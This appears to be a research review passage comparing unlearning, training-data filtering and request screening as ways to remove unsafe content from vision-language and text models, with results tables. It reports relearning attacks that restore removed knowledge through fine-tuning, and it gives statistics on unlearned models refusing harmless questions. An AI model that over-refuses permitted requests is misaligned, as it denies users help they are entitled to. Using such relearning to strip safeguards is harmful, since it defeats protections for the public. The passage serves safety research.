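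The autoencoder also worked in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has the same image encoder. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which processes images at a higher resolution, accuracy on other concepts of the same kind dropped to 51.8%. A developer would therefore have to train a separate autoencoder for each encoder.

### When the model invents something else

After SAUCE removed "bird", LLaVA described a small red-headed bird on a branch as a large red and black cat. This would mislead a user who relied on the description, but Li, Geng and colleagues count it as a success because the description still mentioned other things in the picture, such as the leaves. After SAUCE removed "green", the model called the tree in the same picture yellow, but it also called the bird brown and white and no longer mentioned its red head.

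In *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat invented answers about a forgotten object as a failure of unlearning. They accept either a broader term that is still true, such as "animal" for a dog, or a guess that the model clearly marks as a guess.

Models invent wrong answers after unlearning because the probabilities of the remaining answers still have to add up to 1. Suppose a model labels an object in a picture "dog" with a probability of 90%, "animal" with 6% and "rabbit" with 4%. If unlearning removes "dog" and the other labels keep their relative proportions, "rabbit" rises to 40%. In *LOTUS*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues also list unsafe substitution among the faults of existing methods, and blame a failure to separate specific instances from general concepts.

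Jia and colleagues' method, HFRU, changes only the image encoder. It first trains the encoder on captions with the target swapped for something else, such as "rabbit" for "dog". This stage teaches the very mistake they want to avoid, but it weakens the link between the picture and the word. Reinforcement learning then corrects the mistake. The model writes several answers to each question about the target, and each answer $y$ gets a reward:

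$$R(y) = -\lambda_1 N(y) + \lambda_2 H(y)$$

$N$ is the number of mentions of the target or its synonyms, and $H$ is 1 if the answer contains a broader term. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

With both constants set to 1, the answers "dog", "rabbit" and "animal" score −1, 0 and 1. Training favours only "animal", because only it scores above the average of 0. Without the second term, the answers score −1, 0 and 0, and training favours "rabbit" as much as "animal".

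In tests on objects and faces, HFRU scored above 98% on average for both forgetting and retention, with almost no invented objects. The face test covered only ten people. The forgetting score covers direct questions, such as whether a picture shows a particular person, and open questions, where the reward directly trains the model not to name the target.

For the cupboard photo, using a broader term for bleach, such as "a cleaning product", would be less useful to the second user but much safer than wrongly calling it vinegar, which could get someone hurt.

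### Reversing the weights tied to unsafe content

Safe-CLIP and Unsafe Weights Manipulation (UWM) are methods meant to make CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder, safer. Both use ViSU, a dataset in which each example has a safe caption, a matching safe picture and an unsafe version of each. Safe-CLIP fine-tunes CLIP to match unsafe inputs with their safe counterparts. UWM, introduced in *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2026), changes a small share of the weights without training.

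UWM runs 400 examples of each of 20 unsafe concepts through the model, along with their safe versions. It scores every weight by how much signal passes through it, once for the unsafe inputs and once for the safe ones, and divides the first score by the second:

$$\Phi = \frac{\Phi_{\text{unsafe}}}{\Phi_{\text{safe}}}$$

In each chosen layer, it takes the highest-scoring weights until they make up 2% of the layer's total, and multiplies them by −1.

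| CLIP | Original | Safe-CLIP | UWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption matched to the safe picture | 5.2% | 19.0% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe picture matched to the safe caption | 7.6% | 34.1% | 20.5% |
| Safe caption matched to the safe picture | 73.1% | 50.1% | 71.2% |
| Safe picture matched to the safe caption | 87.4% | 81.5% | 91.4% |
| Average accuracy on 17 classification tests | 72.7% | 54.2% | 61.3% |

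Safe-CLIP redirected more unsafe inputs than UWM, but it also made CLIP more likely to choose an unsafe picture for a safe caption. UWM mostly avoided this, but it still lost 11.4 points on classification tests that don't concern unsafe content. On a test of flower species, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 52.3%. D'Incà and colleagues acknowledge that single weights may encode overlapping knowledge.

How a method chooses which weights to change matters more than how few it changes. Deleting weights according to the gradient of a loss instead reduced classification accuracy to 56.3% with one loss and 43.3% with another. The second accuracy is lower than Safe-CLIP's, even though Safe-CLIP retrains both encoders.

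The measure of safety in the first two rows is also debatable. It counts matching a violent caption to a violent picture as unsafe, so a model scores as safer when it recognises less. But an accurate CLIP makes that match, and a content filter built on CLIP depends on it.

The results differed when the researchers put the edited encoders into LLaVA-1.5-13B and had it caption unsafe pictures. They used another language model to flag unsafe captions and measured caption quality with METEOR, which scores overlap with a reference caption.

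| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-13B | Unsafe captions | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 31.7% | 0.26 |
| UWM | 21.9% | 0.23 |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.0% | 0.26 |
| Safe-CLIP, then UWM | 3.5% | 0.24 |

Here Safe-CLIP was much safer than UWM, without measurably harming the captions. This test is more relevant to a developer of a model like LLaVA than matching pictures to captions, and the method that changed more weights did better on it. But Safe-CLIP had the advantage of being trained on the same dataset. The study did not check whether the safer captions left out the unsafe content or replaced it with something invented.

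### Keeping pictures and text aligned

SineProject, the method by Garg and colleagues that slightly reduced needless refusals in SafeEraser, limits the size of a change instead of its location. The researchers suspected that unlearning harms harmless answers mainly by distorting the connecting module, the only route from picture to language model in LLaVA. They freeze each of its two weight matrices $W$ and add a trainable change inside a sine:

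$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \sin(\Delta W)$$

Because $\sin(\Delta W)$ lies between −1 and 1, no weight can change by more than 1. This limit is loose, since weights in a layer with thousands of inputs are typically a few hundredths in size. For small values, $\sin(\Delta W)$ almost equals $\Delta W$, so the method behaves like ordinary training. The limit can matter only if unlearning would otherwise change some weights by a very large amount.

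Garg and colleagues measured stability with the condition number, which compares how strongly the module's output responds to its most and least influential combinations of weights. If the ratio is very large, a step that is right for one combination is far too big for another. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the ratio for the second matrix rose above 1,000,000 during ordinary unlearning but stayed below 1,000 with SineProject. A measure of how well picture vectors fit in with word vectors also stayed in its recommended range.

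The prompt decouple loss reduced needless refusals much more than stabilizing the connecting module did. Garg and colleagues found that without this loss, SineProject and ordinary PO both had a SARR of 100%. With it, both fell to about 30% or less, and SineProject's SARR was only 4.5 percentage points lower than PO's on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 2.2 points lower on LLaVA-1.5-13B. These results therefore do not show that an unstable connecting module causes most needless refusals.

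SineProject also changes more of the model than its name suggests, because it trains LoRA matrices in the language model at the same time. Those matrices may well have changed the unsafe answers, while the sine function only limited the side effects. The researchers also report that once a developer removes more than a quarter of the knowledge, the model loses other abilities however stable the module is.

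### Would the other methods work on unsafe content?

Only UWM, Safe-CLIP and SineProject were tested on unsafe content in these experiments. The null-space method and *VL-Eraser* removed people, SAUCE removed visual concepts, and HFRU removed objects and faces.

Results on objects may carry over to visually unsafe content, such as nudity or gore, because an image encoder can unlearn wounds in much the same way as it unlearns birds. UWM's effect on LLaVA's captions supports this, although almost 22% of the captions were still unsafe.

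SAUCE's results suggest that categories such as violence would be harder to remove precisely than objects. After removal, the model's accuracy on other concepts of the same kind was 90.6% for objects and sports but 82.7% for colours, emotions and materials. Li, Geng and colleagues suspect that concrete things have more localised features. Violence is more like an emotion than an object because it can appear in many forms.

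These methods seem much less likely to remove dangerous instructions. LLaVA's encoder and connecting module process a picture without the question, so an edit there would stop the model from recognizing the bleach in the cupboard photo no matter which of the two users asked. It would also not stop someone who typed the product names, as tests by Balaji and colleagues confirmed for text requests.

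*VL-Eraser* changes the language model, so it could in principle remove instructions. But its projection protects whatever the retain set's pictures use. If the developer puts the cupboard photo and its safety warning in the retain set, the projection will block most changes that could affect answers about that photo, but if the developer leaves them out, nothing protects the warning.

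## How does unlearning compare with filtering training data and screening requests?

A developer can filter unsafe content out of the training data, use unlearning to remove it from the finished model, or screen requests and answers while the model is in use. In tests on text-only models, filtering withstood attempts to restore the content far better than unlearning did. But filtering has to happen before the language model learns the content, and vision-language models usually start from a language model that has already learned it. Screening is the easiest to correct, but it works only while the developer controls the model.

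| | Cost | Harmless material lost | Correcting a mistake later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Little if planned from the start, a new training run if not | Whatever else the discarded documents would have taught | Content that slipped through needs retraining or another safeguard |
| Unlearning | Minutes to hours for a small model | Abilities that resemble the forget set | The developer can return to the original model and try again |
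| Screening | An extra check on every request or answer | Single answers, while the model keeps the ability | The developer can change the classifier at any time |

The last column applies only to models that the developer still runs. Nobody can recall the copies of a model whose weights are public.

### Filtering a text model from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving a dangerous subject out of a model's training data keeps the model from learning about it. They trained several text-only, 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents related to biological weapons and some without.

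The filter had two stages. The first used key terms, such as "pathogen", that Llama 3.3 70B had listed from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP benchmark's biology forget set. It kept every training document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the rest to determine which to discard. Running it took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

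The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word list had flagged. In the data for the last 50 billion tokens, the word list flagged 9.36% of the documents, but the classifier would have discarded only 4.96%, which means it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as acceptable. A word list for household poisons would also flag harmless text, since "bleach" and "ammonia" appear together in safety warnings at least as naturally as in recipes for poison.

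The researchers had to fix the WMDP test before using it to measure the models' knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions that scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

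On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues class with unlearning methods. Circuit breaking resembles RMU. It trains LoRA matrices to move the model's vectors for harmful text to right angles with the original ones, while keeping the vectors for harmless text unchanged.

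The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities after filtering. But they did not search for knowledge holes the way Ko and colleagues did, and they warn that discarding so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

### Attempts to bring the knowledge back

Filtering showed its main advantage in a relearning test, in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as those with circuit breaking. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject. This fits the view that unlearning mostly suppresses content.

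In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That argument is weaker for household chemicals, because the relevant facts are widely published.

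Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, while the models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use it. The two methods therefore complement each other, and combining them also gave better protection against several other attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

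The same weakness could be greater in a vision-language model, because a user can supply information as a photo of a page. O'Brien and colleagues tested only text models that had not been trained as chatbots, and left multimodal models for later work.

The researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP documents with errors, then mixed the results into the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

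### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that filtered toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety fine-tuning, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than those trained on unfiltered data. This may be because a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it.

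O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to general tendencies, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Facts about pathogens are different because they are precise and come from a small share of the training documents.

Filtering training data works poorly for much of the content in datasets like SafeEraser and VLGuard. A model can write hate speech or comment on a stranger's body without having trained on any special documents. The chemistry of the cupboard photo is precise, but it appears in many documents, and a filter thorough enough to remove it would also remove the safety warnings.

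### Filtering only the multimodal training data

It takes less computation to start with a finished language model and filter only the data that teaches it to handle images. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues used this approach as a baseline for their unlearning methods. They ran Llama Guard 3 Vision, an automatic safety classifier, over the data from both stages of LLaVA-1.5's training, removed every example it flagged, and retrained the model in the usual way.

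| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary training data | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, VLGuard | 64.25% | 65.66% |
| ASR, SPA-VL | 46.42% | 45.66% |
| ASR, MM-SafetyBench | 48.81% | 50.60% |
| ASR, FigStep | 62.00% | 62.00% |
| Refusals of harmless VLGuard questions | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Accuracy, VQAv2 | 78.53% | 79.14% |

Filtering barely changed the rate of unsafe answers on VLGuard, adding about six out of 442, while the unlearning methods NPO and RMU brought the rate below 3%. Filtering also didn't make the model more likely to refuse harmless questions when they began with "share", although the paper lists it with safety fine-tuning among the methods that do. The filtered model refused 0.36% of the harmless questions with either wording.

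The unsafe knowledge most likely came from Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, so filtering the later training data couldn't remove it. This is an inference from how LLaVA was built, and testing it would require training a language model on filtered text and then attaching an image encoder.

Zong and colleagues found a second reason why such filtering achieves little. They gave LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna the same text-only requests, and LLaVA answered more of the unsafe ones. An earlier version of Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data, well under a tenth of a percent of the total. The researchers removed these and retrained LLaVA. The table gives the share of 200 unsafe requests from XSTest that each model did not refuse.

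| | Vicuna | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all weights trained | 9.5% | 26.5% | 22.5% |
| 7B, LoRA | 9.5% | 31.0% | 21.5% |
| 13B, all weights trained | 5.5% | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| 13B, LoRA | 5.5% | 14.5% | 10.5% |

Filtering helped in every case, most with LoRA on the 7B model, but it never brought the rate back to Vicuna's. Zong and colleagues conclude that even training on harmless pictures makes a language model forget some of its safety training. LLaVA-1.5-7B also answered more of XSTest's harmless questions than Vicuna did (91.2% compared with 74.0%), so it had become more likely to answer requests of every kind.

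So Vicuna probably already had the knowledge but often refused to provide it, and training it to handle images made it refuse less often. Removing a few hundred bad examples from the training data neither erases that knowledge nor restores the refusals. A developer who starts from an existing language model needs a method that works on what the model has already learned, such as unlearning or safety fine-tuning.

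### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese AI company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model whose weights it planned to publish by November 4. To limit the model's use in cyberattacks, Moonshot had filtered material on hacking out of the text for a middle phase of training and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

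The company measured the effect by training a similar version without these measures. That version scored 90.5% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the released one scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The released model still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering cancelled only part of the new model's improvement.

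Timing may explain part of this. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) writes that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and that most of the changes were in the later training. If so, the filter came after the base model had learned from its main body of text, as it did with LLaVA. The skill itself probably matters too, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing the program well, and Moonshot wanted to keep general coding skills. Barez and colleagues had warned that abilities built from harmless skills are among the hardest to remove.

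Moonshot says it kept those coding skills. But the lost points also mean the model is less useful to defenders, who look for the same flaws to fix them. The company itself argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

### Screening requests and answers

A screening classifier is a separate model that checks each request, each answer or both, and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. Because it doesn't change the main model, it can't cause knowledge holes. It can also use the context that makes the cupboard photo difficult for unlearning. For that photo, a classifier that checks answers could block the recipe and let the warning through.

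That depends on a classifier that understands the picture and the text together. When Hu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, the pictures made almost no difference, so their tests give no evidence that it can detect harm that arises only when the two are combined.

Classifiers also miss a lot of unsafe content. When Balaji and colleagues tested a version of Llama Guard, it missed 49% of the answers that people judged unsafe. A company's own classifier may be much better, but O'Brien and colleagues expect even good ones to let some attacks through.

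For the second user, it matters more how often screening blocks a harmless question about a picture. We have no good figure for this to compare with the refusal rates of unlearned models. The closest comes from the same check by Balaji and colleagues, where people disagreed with about one in ten of the classifier's flags. The answers it flagged came from tests full of unsafe requests, so a larger share of flags would be mistaken in ordinary use.

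When unsafe requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are unsafe, and that a classifier catches all of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 100 unsafe requests and 999 harmless ones, so about ten out of eleven blocked requests are harmless, although 99% of harmless requests still get through. An unlearned model that refused a third of the questions near its forget set, as LLaVA-1.5-7B did after PO in a test by You and colleagues, could be worse than this classifier for people who ask about sensitive subjects but better for everyone else.

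Mistakes in screening are easy to repair. If users complain that they can't ask about cleaning products, the company can adjust the classifier the same day without retraining the main model. A company that hosts a model trained on filtered data can also restore some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult a database of sensitive knowledge when it answers trusted users.

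When a model's weights are public, users can run it without the classifier that screens requests, so filtering training data and unlearning are the main ways to limit what the model itself can do.

### What developers say they use

By August 2025, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how well it had worked. Moonshot's before-and-after scores are more informative, although they cover only one skill.

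It is unclear whether any leading developer has used unlearning on a multimodal model that it released. The unlearned models in the studies discussed here were research versions, mostly of small open models, and Moonshot describes removing material from training, not from a finished model. Companies could be using unlearning without announcing it, particularly as PO is hard to tell apart from ordinary safety fine-tuning.
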